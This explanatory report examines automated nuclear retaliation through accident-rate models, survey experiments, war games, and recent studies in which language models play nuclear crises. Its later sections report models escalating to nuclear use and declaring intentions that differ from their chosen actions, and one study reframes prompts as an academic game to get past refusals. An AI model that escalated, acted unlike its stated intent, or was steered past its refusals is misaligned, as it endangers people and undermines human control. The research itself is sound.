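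Mistaken launches would be much more common if a single fault could produce both a false missile warning and a false report of an explosion. If this happened with one false missile warning in 1,000, the machine would launch by mistake about once in 1,000 years. Test data could produce both false reports, because a complete simulation of an attack might include warheads exploding. According to the GAO, the NORAD computer that received the test data in November 1979 also processed reports of nuclear explosions.

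Using two kinds of sensor also does not protect against an error introduced after their data have been combined. Barrett gives the example of the 1980 chip failure, when the satellites and radars were working properly but the equipment that passed on NORAD's results was faulty.

A real explosion can also cause a false alarm. The terrorist bomb in Barrett's Perimeter scenario sets off the instruments and cuts communications at the same time, so a single event meets two conditions that look independent. Barrett also raises the possibility of an attack by a third country, such as China, that might well strike both cities and command links.

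Meteoroids can also resemble nuclear explosions. In October 1990 one exploded over the central Pacific with more energy than 1,000 tonnes of TNT, and American satellites registered a possible nuclear event. The Defense Department took several months to establish what it was. Barrett cites an estimate of about eight explosions of at least that size around the world each year, and about one as powerful as 20,000 tonnes of TNT. If they are spread evenly over the globe, one of at least 1,000 tonnes happens over Russia roughly every four years. Most would be too high or too far from the sensors to matter, and designers could program the machine to reject many of the rest by also requiring a radiation reading. But it might then miss a real attack that had destroyed its radiation detectors.

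### False launches and missed attacks

Making a machine more cautious reduces mistaken launches but increases missed attacks. Let *a* be the number of real attacks expected each year and *m* the share of them that people would fail to answer but the machine would answer. Let *w* be the number of mistaken launches the machine adds each year, *V* the value of answering an attack, and *C* the cost of a mistaken launch. The machine breaks even when

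*w* × *C* = *a* × *m* × *V*

Suppose people would fail to answer half of all attacks, and the machine would answer all of the ones they missed. With one attack every 1,000 years, the machine would answer an attack that people would not once every 2,000 years. If it was active all year with the 99% check, it would also launch by mistake 20 times in those 2,000 years. To justify the machine, answering one attack would have to do 20 times as much good as a mistaken launch does harm. That is very hard to defend if the only benefit comes after deterrence has failed.

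Supporters of automatic retaliation expect the main benefit to come from deterrence. If the machine prevents a share *d* of attacks, and a war that begins by mistake is as bad as one that begins with an attack, then it has to prevent more wars than it starts:

*w* < *a* × *d*

If it would prevent half of all attacks, the limit is 0.0005 mistaken launches a year, or one every 2,000 years. The next table applies this limit to the machines described above, assuming that all real attacks come on days when the machine is active.

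| Machine | Mistaken launches a year | Within the limit of 0.0005? |
|---|---|---|
| Active all year, 99% check | 0.01 | No |
| Active ten days a year, 99% check | 0.0003 | Yes |
| The same, with alarms ten times as common in crises | 0.003 | No |
| Active all year, also requires an explosion, independent errors | 0.00001 | Yes |
| The same, with a shared fault in one warning in 1,000 | 0.001 | No |

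The answer depends on the amount of clustering and the rate of shared faults, both of which are very hard to measure before a war. It also depends on *d*. If an attacker already expects retaliation, the machine prevents almost no attacks and the limit falls towards zero. However, leaders who trusted the machine might be less likely to launch on a false warning themselves, and any mistaken launches it prevented this way would be subtracted from *w*.

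### Published estimates of accidental war

Barrett and colleagues built a mathematical model of how often the United States or Russia would launch in response to a false alarm. The model breaks the process into steps that an automatic launch system would change, though it does not include such a system. They ran the model 10,000 times, each time drawing every uncertain number at random from a range, and looked at the spread of results.

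They assumed that the yearly chance of a crisis between the two countries was between zero and 6%, most likely 2%, and that a crisis would last 13 to 30 days. They took the frequency of false alarms from the American figures for 1977 to 1983 and applied it to both countries. In one version, leaders might launch on a false alarm at any time, and in the other, only in a crisis.

| Yearly chance of a mistaken launch | Possible at any time | Possible only in a crisis |
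|---|---|---|
| Average | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| Range covering 90% of results | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |
| Median if both countries lower their alert half the time | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Median if both keep missile submarines far from the other's coast | 0.3% | 0.03% |

If the average risk of a mistaken launch were 2% a year, the chance of getting through 40 years without one would be about 45%, and at 7% a year it would be about 5%. The lack of a nuclear war is therefore evidence against the top of the range, but it does not show whether the risk is 1% or 0.01% a year.

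The least certain part of the model is what leaders would do. Barrett and colleagues found no relevant case from a crisis, so they treated every chance of a launch from zero to 100% as equally likely, which gives an average of 50%. For calmer times they used a single case, the Norwegian rocket, on the understanding that Russian leaders had considered a response and decided against it. From that case, their formula gives an average of one in three. If Podvig is right that Yeltsin probably never used his suitcase during the alarm, even that case does not show what a leader would do.

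A machine that launched on the same evidence would raise these chances to 100%. With the rest of the model unchanged, that would double the average number of mistaken launches in crises and triple it in calmer times. The increase is this small only because leaders in the model already launch so often. If presidents would reject 999 out of 1,000 false warnings, as analysts with more confidence in them might expect, replacing them with the machine would multiply mistaken launches by 1,000.

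The model also assumes that Russian procedures work much like American ones. Podvig describes a Soviet practice of waiting for explosions before launching, which would remove most of the Russian share of the risk if Russia still follows it. But Barrett and colleagues warn that the model leaves out many ways the system might fail.

Other estimates disagree even more widely. The review *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk* finds that assessments of the likelihood of nuclear war rest largely on intuition and range from zero to certainty. Barrett and colleagues advise readers to give more weight to ranges and trends than to particular numbers. One trend is that the risk falls roughly in proportion to the time forces spend off alert, which supports keeping any automatic system dormant outside crises.

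### Whether AI would improve warning

Adjusting a detector to raise fewer false alarms usually makes it miss more attacks, but supporters of AI argue that a better detector could reduce both errors. A program trained on years of satellite pictures might tell sunlight on clouds from a rocket's exhaust, and so reject more false alarms without missing more real missiles.

The historical alarms give this argument some support. The 1983 alarm came from software that handled unusual lighting badly, a problem that better image recognition could plausibly solve. After the chip failure in June 1980, NORAD added programs that checked whether each outgoing message matched its source data. Simple software like this would have caught the error before any bomber crew started its engines.

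The main objection is that nobody has data from a real nuclear attack. Engineers can measure fairly well how often a program rejects harmless events and recognises one missile, because false alarms are plentiful and missile tests provide examples of single launches. They cannot measure how often it would recognise hundreds of missiles while an enemy jammed radars, blinded satellites and sent false signals. In the calculations above, they could test the 99% figure against experience, but the 95% figure would come from simulations.

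A simulation contains the attack its designers expect, and a real attacker would try something else. Simulated attacks can also set off false alarms in a warning system, as in January 1978 and November 1979, when both alarms began with data that engineers had made to look like an attack. A program trained on realistic simulations would have particular trouble rejecting one that reached it by accident. After the 1979 alarm, the Air Force spent about $16 million on a separate test site to keep test data out of the live system. That should prevent the same mistake, but the GAO cautioned that "no system can be built to cover all exceptions".

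Even the rate at which a machine accepts false alarms would take time to establish. If it is active all year and faces one serious false alarm a year, it must reject 99.95% of them to stay within the limit of 0.0005 mistaken launches a year. Its owners would need to see it reject about 6,000 in a row to be 95% confident of that. If they counted every possible threat, at the American rate from 1977 to 1983, they would reach 6,000 in about 42 years, but most of those threats were easier to dismiss than the serious alarms.

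Better warning systems might also change how people behave. Podvig lists the poor reliability of Soviet equipment among the reasons that false alarms did not lead to war, because operators expected malfunctions and interpreted strange signals as such. If AI made false alarms very rare, officers would have good reason to trust the next warning, and less practice at questioning one. Total risk could still fall, since there would be fewer false alarms to misjudge. It would rise only if the chance of officers believing a false alarm grew by a larger factor than the number of false alarms fell.

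### A record of cases that ended well

Every case in this record ended without a nuclear launch. If one had ended in a large nuclear war, there might be nobody left to study it. Historians would therefore find an unbroken series of rejected alarms whether people are very good at rejecting them or have been lucky.

The series is also short. Even if each serious alarm had a 39% chance of leading to a launch, there would be about a 5% chance of getting through all six without a launch. The hundreds of lesser alarms suggest that people are much better than that at dismissing weak warnings, but they provide little evidence of how people would respond to a convincing warning in the middle of a crisis.

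Other biases work in the opposite direction. Close calls make good stories, and later research has cast doubt on the most dramatic versions of the 1979, 1983 and 1995 alarms. Secrecy could hide either kind of case. Podvig's knowledge of Soviet alarms comes mostly from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, though he is fairly confident that the most serious alarms are now public.

The record also contains no real attacks, so it can't show whether officers would mistake a real attack for a false alarm. They have been right every time they decided that a warning was false, but a machine that rejected every warning would have the same record and would miss the first real attack.

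## Experiments with people and simulated crises with AI

No government has ever told an enemy that a computer would launch its nuclear weapons, so there is no historical example of how an enemy would react. Officials have also rarely faced a convincing false warning in the middle of a crisis. Researchers have tried to fill these gaps with surveys, experiments and war games. Since 2024 they have also run simulated crises in which language models, the programs behind chatbots, make the decisions.

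### A nuclear threat from a machine

Schwartz and Horowitz's *Out of the Loop* (2025) reports what appears to be the only direct experiment on automated nuclear threats. In its scenario, set in 2030, Russia is still led by Vladimir Putin and invades Estonia, a NATO member. Putin warns NATO not to attack the invading troops with missiles or strike aircraft. All participants first read an ambiguous version of the warning, in which Putin said only that Russian radars and satellites could detect such an attack.

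They then read an explicit threat in which Putin promised to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign of NATO action. In one version he would make the final decision himself, and in the other AI would launch the weapon automatically if Russia's warning systems detected NATO missiles or aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order, and in the automated one they had also confirmed that the system was on.

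For the first study, in September 2023, Schwartz and Horowitz recruited 800 British adults, about half of whom read each explicit version of the threat. Making the threat explicit had a clear effect, whoever controlled the weapons. The share who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied it rose from 35% to 56%, and support for defying it fell from 54% to 45%. Automation strengthened the threat further. People who read the automated version rated the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than those who read the human-controlled one, and 20% of them strongly opposed defying Russia, compared with 10.9% of the human-controlled group.

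Participants also put the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake, even if NATO held back, about 13 points higher. This complicates the result, because a threat gives people a reason to back down only if backing down makes them safer. Automation raised the perceived danger of defying Russia and of giving in by about the same amount, so someone who cared only about avoiding a nuclear attack had no stronger reason to give in to an automated threat than to a human-controlled one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident could still help the threatening state in brinkmanship.

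The second study, in February 2024, surveyed about 1,060 British adults. Schwartz and Horowitz made the wording milder by removing the sentences about whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision, because a real system might have an override. Automation still made the threat more believable, but its effect on people's willingness to defy Russia was no longer statistically significant. In a later article, they reported a gain in credibility of over 13 points in a survey of more than 1,000 people, which suggests that the milder wording did not weaken automation's effect on credibility.

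In October 2024 they put the milder version to 117 British MPs. Each MP read all three threats, with the two explicit ones in random order. The table compares the automated threat with the human-controlled one in each study.

| Participants | Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO defies Russia | Willingness to defy Russia | Perceived chance of accidental use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 adults | About 12 points higher | Lower; 20% strongly opposed, against 10.9% | About 13 points higher |
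| About 1,060 adults, milder wording | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 MPs, milder wording | 39.1% against 38.5%; no significant difference | About 9 points lower | 28.2% against 26.3%; no significant difference |

### Why the politicians answered differently

Most of the public thought Putin would carry out an explicit threat, whereas MPs put the chance at a little under 40%, with or without automation. Schwartz and Horowitz think MPs may understand nuclear deterrence better and so find it harder to believe that Russia would risk retaliation. MPs may also be more confident that a government would test such a system before using it, which would explain why they did not expect more accidents.

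MPs were less willing to defy a machine even though they did not find it more dangerous, which is harder to explain. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two possible reasons. MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for the machine, which is unfamiliar and can't be bargained with, and so wanted to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought voters would more easily forgive them for backing down from something unprecedented.

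Chance may also have played a part. Nine percentage points among 117 MPs is about ten people. On the seven-point scale that MPs used to answer, the automated threat gained 0.18 points, and a gain at least that large would occur about 4% of the time if automation made no difference. Schwartz and Horowitz had predicted a gain beforehand and tested only for that. Testing for a difference in either direction would roughly double the probability. The result for MPs is therefore suggestive, and a second survey of politicians could easily weaken it.

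### From a survey to a crisis

An MP risks nothing by saying in a survey that Britain should defend Estonia. A prime minister making the real decision would spend days arguing with allies, receiving new intelligence, and hearing generals propose ways to help Estonia without triggering the machine. The prime minister would also have to judge whether the machine existed, and convincing an adversary of that is the hardest part of making the threat believable. Schwartz and Horowitz told participants that intelligence agencies had confirmed the machine's existence, so they measured how well the threat works after that part has succeeded.

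The experiment also tested an aggressor's threat to use nuclear weapons first. Participants did not consider a threat to retaliate for an attack on the homeland, where automation might add less because the threat is already easier to believe. They also did not consider an attacker who hoped to kill the leaders, to whom automation might matter more.

Knowing that a rival relies heavily on AI may not change anyone's behaviour. In early 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, ran crisis games with players who had at least ten years' experience in national security. The organisers randomly varied what players knew about a rival's use of AI, and CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that the rival's level of AI had no observable effect on strategy. The British participants, by contrast, read that a machine would fire a nuclear weapon at their country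 if NATO took a particular action. Such a specific threat is probably harder to ignore than a general description of a rival's technology.

The estimates of accidental use are also opinions, and neither the public's fear nor MPs' trust shows whether a system is safe. Expert opinion calls for the same caution. Schwartz and Horowitz cite surveys by Onderco and Zutt of 85 experts from around the world, a large majority of whom thought that emerging technologies such as AI increase the risk of unintended nuclear escalation. The experts presumably knew more than the public, but none of them had seen an automatic launch system fail or succeed. Their answers also covered new technology in general, most of which leaves the launch decision with people.

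### Whether people trust a computer too much

If a machine only gives advice, safety depends partly on whether people can reject the advice when it is wrong. Researchers study this by giving people a task, offering them a computer's recommendation, and counting how often they follow it. They look for automation bias and its opposite, algorithm aversion, which means rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine.

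In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries and found that whether people relied on AI too much or too little depended on how much they knew about it. Those who knew least tended to distrust it slightly. People with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew most.

Soldiers seem to judge AI advice better than the public does. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, with 702 members of the public from similar backgrounds. According to Defense One (2026), the researchers wanted to find out whether the pressures of battle would make soldiers more likely to trust faulty advice. The cadets were less prone to automation bias and understood more accurately what AI could do. But they were answering a survey, which cannot reproduce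 the pressures of battle.

A larger study with soldiers found no automation bias. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), researchers built a close replica of a real AI system that helps choose targets and used it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel (Schneier, *AI for Military Support*, 2026). An account for the Carnegie Endowment, apparently of the same research, reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI system. The gap was widest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

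This is good evidence against the idea that soldiers always defer to computers. It is weaker evidence that they can spot a computer's mistakes, because somebody can distrust a machine without knowing when it is wrong. Scepticism alone reduces one risk in the always/never dilemma by increasing the other. Suppose one officer accepts 95% of real missile warnings and 20% of false ones, while a more sceptical colleague accepts 70% and 5%. If a hundred false warnings arrived for every real one, the first officer would accept 20 of the false ones and the sceptic five. But the sceptic would have a 30% chance of missing the real attack, against 5% for the first officer.

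### A person in the loop for a few minutes

These experiments offer some reassurance about a president who has to judge a computer's warning. A nuclear launch would cause more collateral damage than any strike the Israeli participants considered, so if their reluctance carries over, a president would be slow to act on such a warning.

The Israeli finding might not carry over to a nuclear warning. An officer who turns down an air strike can often order it later, but a president who rejects a real warning might lose the missiles in their silos within minutes. A president would also be unlikely to have a separate human report on the incoming missiles, since satellites and radars provide most of the evidence. More detailed explanations reduced distrust in the Israeli research, but they might be just as persuasive when the machine was wrong, and a designer who wanted people to use a warning system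 would probably include them.

*What is Human in Judgment?* argues that training in decision-making and in AI can reduce automation bias. Officers at a warning centre could receive plenty of both, but presidents rarely practise for a nuclear attack. The paper also points out that an organisation can order its members to trust a system more than its accuracy justifies. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had learned to react quickly and trust their equipment. Even if an experiment finds no automation bias in individual soldiers, their instructions may still be mistaken.

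AI could also give the president more time to question a warning. Pranay Vaddi, a former senior director for arms control on the National Security Council staff, suggested in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that it could combine intelligence faster than people can, and perhaps more accurately. He said even a few minutes would matter. He also expected that AI might recommend targets, for example by working out which ones other weapons had already destroyed. Such recommendations could leave the president approving a plan that nobody in the room had time to check.

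No public experiment seems to have given a leader and advisers a simulated nuclear warning, AI advice that may be wrong, and only minutes to decide. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* calls for more experimental war games to observe how people and machines work together under pressure. Such a game could measure how often a team rejects false warnings and accepts real ones under several time limits. Comparing the results across time limits would show whether a person adds much protection in the last few minutes.

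### War games about hacking nuclear command

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used a war game with 580 players to study how cyber weapons might affect a nuclear crisis. The players included military officers, government officials and academics from around the world. Schneider told The Record that she generally puts people in groups of four to six, gives them roles such as head of state and finance minister, and has them discuss a crisis as a national security council would.

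Some groups had a cyber exploit, a way to attack the enemy's nuclear command system through a hidden weakness, and many of them used it. Schwartz and Horowitz report that in one scenario, 11% to 21% of the groups with an exploit also chose to launch a nuclear attack.

That is a high rate for a decision that no leader has made since 1945, but it is based on few decisions. If the groups had Schneider's usual four to six members, there were about 100 to 145 groups in the whole experiment, and only some held an exploit in that scenario. Some of those that attacked might have done so without the exploit, and players also knew that nobody would die.

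Schneider and colleagues found that fear of being hacked gave players no immediate incentive to strike first, although they had expected it might push players to do so before they lost control of their own weapons. The researchers were more worried that players who held an exploit would be overconfident and might try to destroy the enemy's nuclear forces, believing they had already disabled its command system. The researchers also found that players who feared for their own command system were drawn towards pre-delegation or automation.

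This last reaction could make the problem worse. A government that automates retaliation because it fears losing its communications gives an enemy a more valuable target to hack. An enemy that thinks it can disable the machine also has a reason to act soon, before the defender finds and fixes the weakness.

A network's design affects how tempting a target it is. Schneider (2026) argues that highly centralised command nodes make a network more efficient but can encourage deliberate nuclear escalation, while complex and entangled networks make accidental use more likely. A single launch computer would be an extreme case of centralisation. Designers could spread its functions over many computers and links, but the system would then be more complicated to test.

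### Language models playing a nuclear crisis

In the hacking games, people made every decision. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues put language models in charge of invented countries and let them interact over many turns. Most of the models escalated. Some entered arms races, which in rare cases ended in nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) describes the escalation as sudden and without a reliable pattern. Rivera's team also devised a way to score escalation over time, which *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) and other studies adapted. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a game about a crisis between the United States and China, although the game had no nuclear options.

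Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used the newer models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each led one of two invented nuclear powers, which resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On every turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced.

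Both sides moved at the same time and had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The side that chose the more forceful action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Choices at the nuclear level carried a 5 to 15% risk of an accident that made the action more extreme than the one the model had chosen. The opponent received only the result, with no indication that it was an accident.

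Payne ran 21 games with a total of 329 turns. In 95% of the games, at least one side crossed the threshold he calls tactical nuclear use, meaning limited strikes on military targets, and 76% reached threats against major cities. Three times, a side went as far as all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose this deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose less extreme actions, which accidents then escalated to all-out war. In one of them, GPT-5.2 had described its planned strikes as "strictly limited to military targets".

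The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when they were losing. Their nuclear threats and strikes seldom made an opponent retreat. The other side de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions.

King's College London, in *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, gave 95% as the share of scenarios in which models threatened nuclear strikes, while Payne's paper gives it as the share with tactical nuclear use. Payne counts every action above a certain point on the scale, including two that are threats. Some of the games he counted may therefore have involved a threat to destroy cities without anyone firing a weapon.

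### What the games rewarded

The rules of Payne's game favoured escalation because forceful actions won territory, and some of the instructions also favoured it. In one scenario, the models were told that the enemy was preparing a massive nuclear strike and that the side that struck first "will likely survive and dominate". In another, they were told that defeat would destroy their country's government and that they had to consider all options.

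GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in all eight of its games with a deadline, but in only one of the six without. Payne warns that he cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from the rest of the story, because the scenarios with deadlines also had different stakes. Even so, someone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have thought it much more restrained than it was in the others.

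In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) argue that contests between language models should not be treated as war games, because war games exist to study human judgement and these contests provide data about language models. They are not surprised that the models escalate, because the best-known books on nuclear strategy analyse threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. Officials tend to discuss their doubts in private, where no model can learn from them. Panda and Reddie think language models would be more useful for writing scenarios and analysing what human players did.

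Their objection is a good reason not to use Payne's results to predict what a president would do. It is weaker if the question is whether to give a language model launch authority, because the model's own behaviour is then what matters. But for the results to be useful, the game would have to resemble the job the model would do, and a fight for territory is very different from deciding whether an attack has happened.

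### The same model under different conditions

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to choose only the last move in a ten-round game. The model advised a nuclear-armed country against one that had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. Launching a nuclear strike guaranteed a win without risk. Touchent presented the scenario as an academic game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer direct questions about using nuclear weapons. The instructions mentioned neither civilians nor ethics, and told the model that its leaders expected it to win.

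He ran each version 30 times. When its side was already winning and had no need to launch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. When the two sides were level, it launched in 93% of the English runs and 17% of the Japanese ones. When its side was losing badly, the language made little difference. Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs whatever the language.

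When Touchent added a line telling Claude Sonnet to do all its thinking in English, its launch rate in the scenario where it had no need to launch rose from 40% to 93%. With the same English prompt but an instruction to think in Japanese, the rate was 37%. The facts of the crisis were the same in all three cases. Touchent found that the model's Japanese reasoning often included moral costs. He suspects this is because Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on their victims, but this is a guess, since he could not inspect the training data.

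In a broader test, Jensen and colleagues wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and turned them into 9,514 prompts by changing the country the model was advising and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models answered every prompt five times by choosing from a short list of options, which produced 380,560 responses. Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its escalation answers. Threats to use them were more common, at 8% to 22%.

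On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in policy, since some countries openly threaten early nuclear use. Adding sentences to the prompt about a threat to national survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate significantly for three models, by four to eight percentage points.

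| Study | Models | Task | Choice of nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | 3 | 21 games between two nuclear powers | At least one side crossed the tactical threshold in 95% of games |
| Touchent | 9 | One move in a game where launching always wins | Between 0 and 100% of runs, depending on the model, language and situation |
| Jensen and colleagues | 8 | Multiple-choice questions on 151 scenarios | Under 2% of escalation answers for every model |

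All three studies tested GPT-5.2, and their results differ too much for a single number to describe its tendency to use nuclear weapons. It chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers to Jensen's escalation questions, crossed Payne's tactical threshold in 64% of its games, and launched in at least 93% of Touchent's runs.

Part of the difference comes from repetition, because a low rate per decision can become a high rate over a long crisis. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, with both sides choosing each turn, which makes about 31 choices per game. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it. The rest of the difference probably comes from the rewards, the instructions and the way a game builds on its earlier moves.

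### A machine that chooses and a machine that follows a rule

A machine with fixed rules, such as the proposed automatic mode for Perimeter, gives the same result for the same sensor readings, but a language model can make different choices when given the same description of a situation. In Jensen's study, all five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

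Some of that variation comes from randomness in how the models select words, which engineers can reduce. Jensen and colleagues left it at a common setting and also shuffled the order of the options. Reducing the randomness would make a model more likely to give the same answer to exactly the same text. But two real warnings would never produce exactly the same text, and Touchent's experiment shows how much a single added instruction can matter. Consistency also does not guarantee restraint, since Gemini gave the most consistent answers to the escalation questions and chose nuclear use most often.

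Designers could instead run the model several times and launch only if every run agreed. Suppose a model would launch in 90% of runs during a real attack and in 10% during a false alarm. Requiring five runs to agree would cut the chance of launching in a false alarm to 0.001%, but it would also cut the chance of launching in a real attack to 59%. These figures assume that the errors are independent, although a false warning that caused an error in one run might well cause it in all five.

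A language model has an advantage over a fixed rule because it can consider context, and Jensen's study offers a little evidence of this. Two of Jensen's colleagues read a small sample of answers in full and found that a quarter of those advising China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. People can consider context too, but the study included no human answers to compare with the models'. Presidents might also give different answers if they faced the same crisis five times.

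None of the three studies gave a model the job of an automatic retaliation system, which is to decide whether a nuclear attack has occurred and whether anyone is left to order a response. Their scenarios were mostly about how far a country should go to get what it wanted. For a more relevant test, researchers could mix reconstructions of the 1979, 1980 and 1983 false alarms with simulated attacks, describe each one in many ways, and count both the mistaken launches and the missed attacks. They could also give the same cases to a fixed-rule program and to experienced officers. The simulated attacks would still be guesses about what a real one would look like, and the models may have been trained on accounts of how the false alarms ended.

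## What governments have promised about human control

Four of the nine nuclear-armed states (the United States, Britain, France and China) have publicly promised to keep people in control of the use of nuclear weapons. Their promises differ in how much of the launch process they cover.

### The four promises

The United States made its broadest promise in the October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy. The administration committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use. The word "informing" means the promise also covers work done before a launch order, such as assessing a warning.

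Britain's defence ministry promised in June 2022 to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons, however it used AI in its strategic systems. The following month, Britain, France and the United States jointly promised "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions about using nuclear weapons. The American government put similar wording into a draft international declaration on military AI in February 2023. It removed the wording before publishing the final version that November, so the dozens of states that endorsed the declaration made no promise in it about nuclear weapons.

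In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, urged China and Russia to make the same promise as the three allies. On 16 November 2024 President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", words quoted in the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). This is the only one of these promises that two rivals made together. It is narrower than the American promise of 2022 because it mentions only the decision, not the work that informs it.

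Biden left office two months later, and a new administration can replace its predecessor's nuclear policy. In August 2026, Pentagon officials previewed changes to which strikes a president could order. The changes would give more weight to tactical weapons and limited strikes, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026). A president with more options for limited strikes might rely more on software to compare them, even if only the president could order a strike.

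### States that have not made the promise

In its December 2025 resolution, the General Assembly noted these four states' promises and urged others to make "similar explicit declarations". It cited no promises by Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea, which suggests that the resolution's drafters knew of none.

Some of these states have public rules about who may order nuclear use. Russia's 2024 doctrine reserves the decision to the president. India announced in 2003 that only its civilian political leaders could authorise nuclear retaliation, and Pakistan has a National Command Authority headed by the prime minister. North Korea's law gives Kim Jong Un all decisive powers but also requires an "automatic" strike if an attack endangers the command system. Israel could not easily publish such rules because it has never acknowledged having nuclear weapons.

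A rule that reserves the launch decision for one person does not stop that person from deciding in advance. A Russian president who activated an automatic mode in Perimeter could say he had made the decision himself, as Russian doctrine requires. But a state's failure to promise human control is weak evidence that it plans to automate a launch, since governments keep most of their nuclear procedures secret.

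### Votes at the United Nations

In 2025, the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, a nonbinding text proposed by Mexico. The Assembly demanded "human control and oversight" over all nuclear command, control and communications, not just the launch decision. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies that explain how they maintain this control and confirm that their systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use.

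The UN General Assembly's disarmament committee approved the text by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States. The full General Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, also with 44 abstentions. According to *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from the Singapore research institute RSIS, every nuclear weapons state either abstained or voted against. China, India and Pakistan did not vote against the text in committee, so they probably abstained.

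Three of the states that voted against had already promised human control, so the vote is poor evidence of who wants machines to launch nuclear weapons. They may have objected to the wider demand, or to publishing details of their command systems. France and Britain do not seem to have objected to UN work on military AI in general. Only Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against a broader resolution on that subject. The American delegation warned that it could lead to "a global governance regime" for AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

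Diplomats made little progress with the nuclear-armed states in 2026. The review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main treaty on the spread of nuclear weapons, failed to address AI in nuclear forces, according to the Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026). At a meeting on 4 December, the 75 parties to a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine of those states boycotted the meeting, according to an Associated Press story carried by 95.5 WSB, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, lists this divide between states with and without nuclear weapons among the limits on what the 2025 resolution can achieve.

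### American law

Congress put a version of the promise into the defence act for 2025, which Biden signed in December 2024. Section 1638, *Sense of Congress with respect to use of artificial intelligence*, makes it American policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. These safeguards include checking messages from those in command and "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

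Congress also states in Section 1638 that AI could help protect communications and warning networks, speed up planning and model how weapons work. Encode, a campaign group that helped to develop the section, interprets it in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* as allowing AI in early warning and communications while people give the final authorisation. The section sets no penalty and does not require the Pentagon to report on whether it follows the policy.

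The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence act, finished on 10 June 2026, contains a stricter rule. It would forbid using autonomous systems or AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the draft does not ban AI from choosing nuclear targets, a ban Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. Congress had not enacted the defence act when the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) appeared on 8 December.

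### What the wording leaves open

The table applies the five decision points to four of these texts.

| Decision point | American promise, 2022 | US–China statement, 2024 | American law, 2024 | UN resolution, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the trigger conditions? | People, if this counts as "informing" the decision | Not covered | Not covered | Not specified, beyond general human oversight |
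| Who approves them? | People, if this counts as "informing" the decision | Not covered | Not covered | Not specified, beyond general human oversight |
| Who activates the system? | Not specified | Not specified; activation might count as the decision | Not specified; activation might count as the human action | Not specified, beyond general human control |
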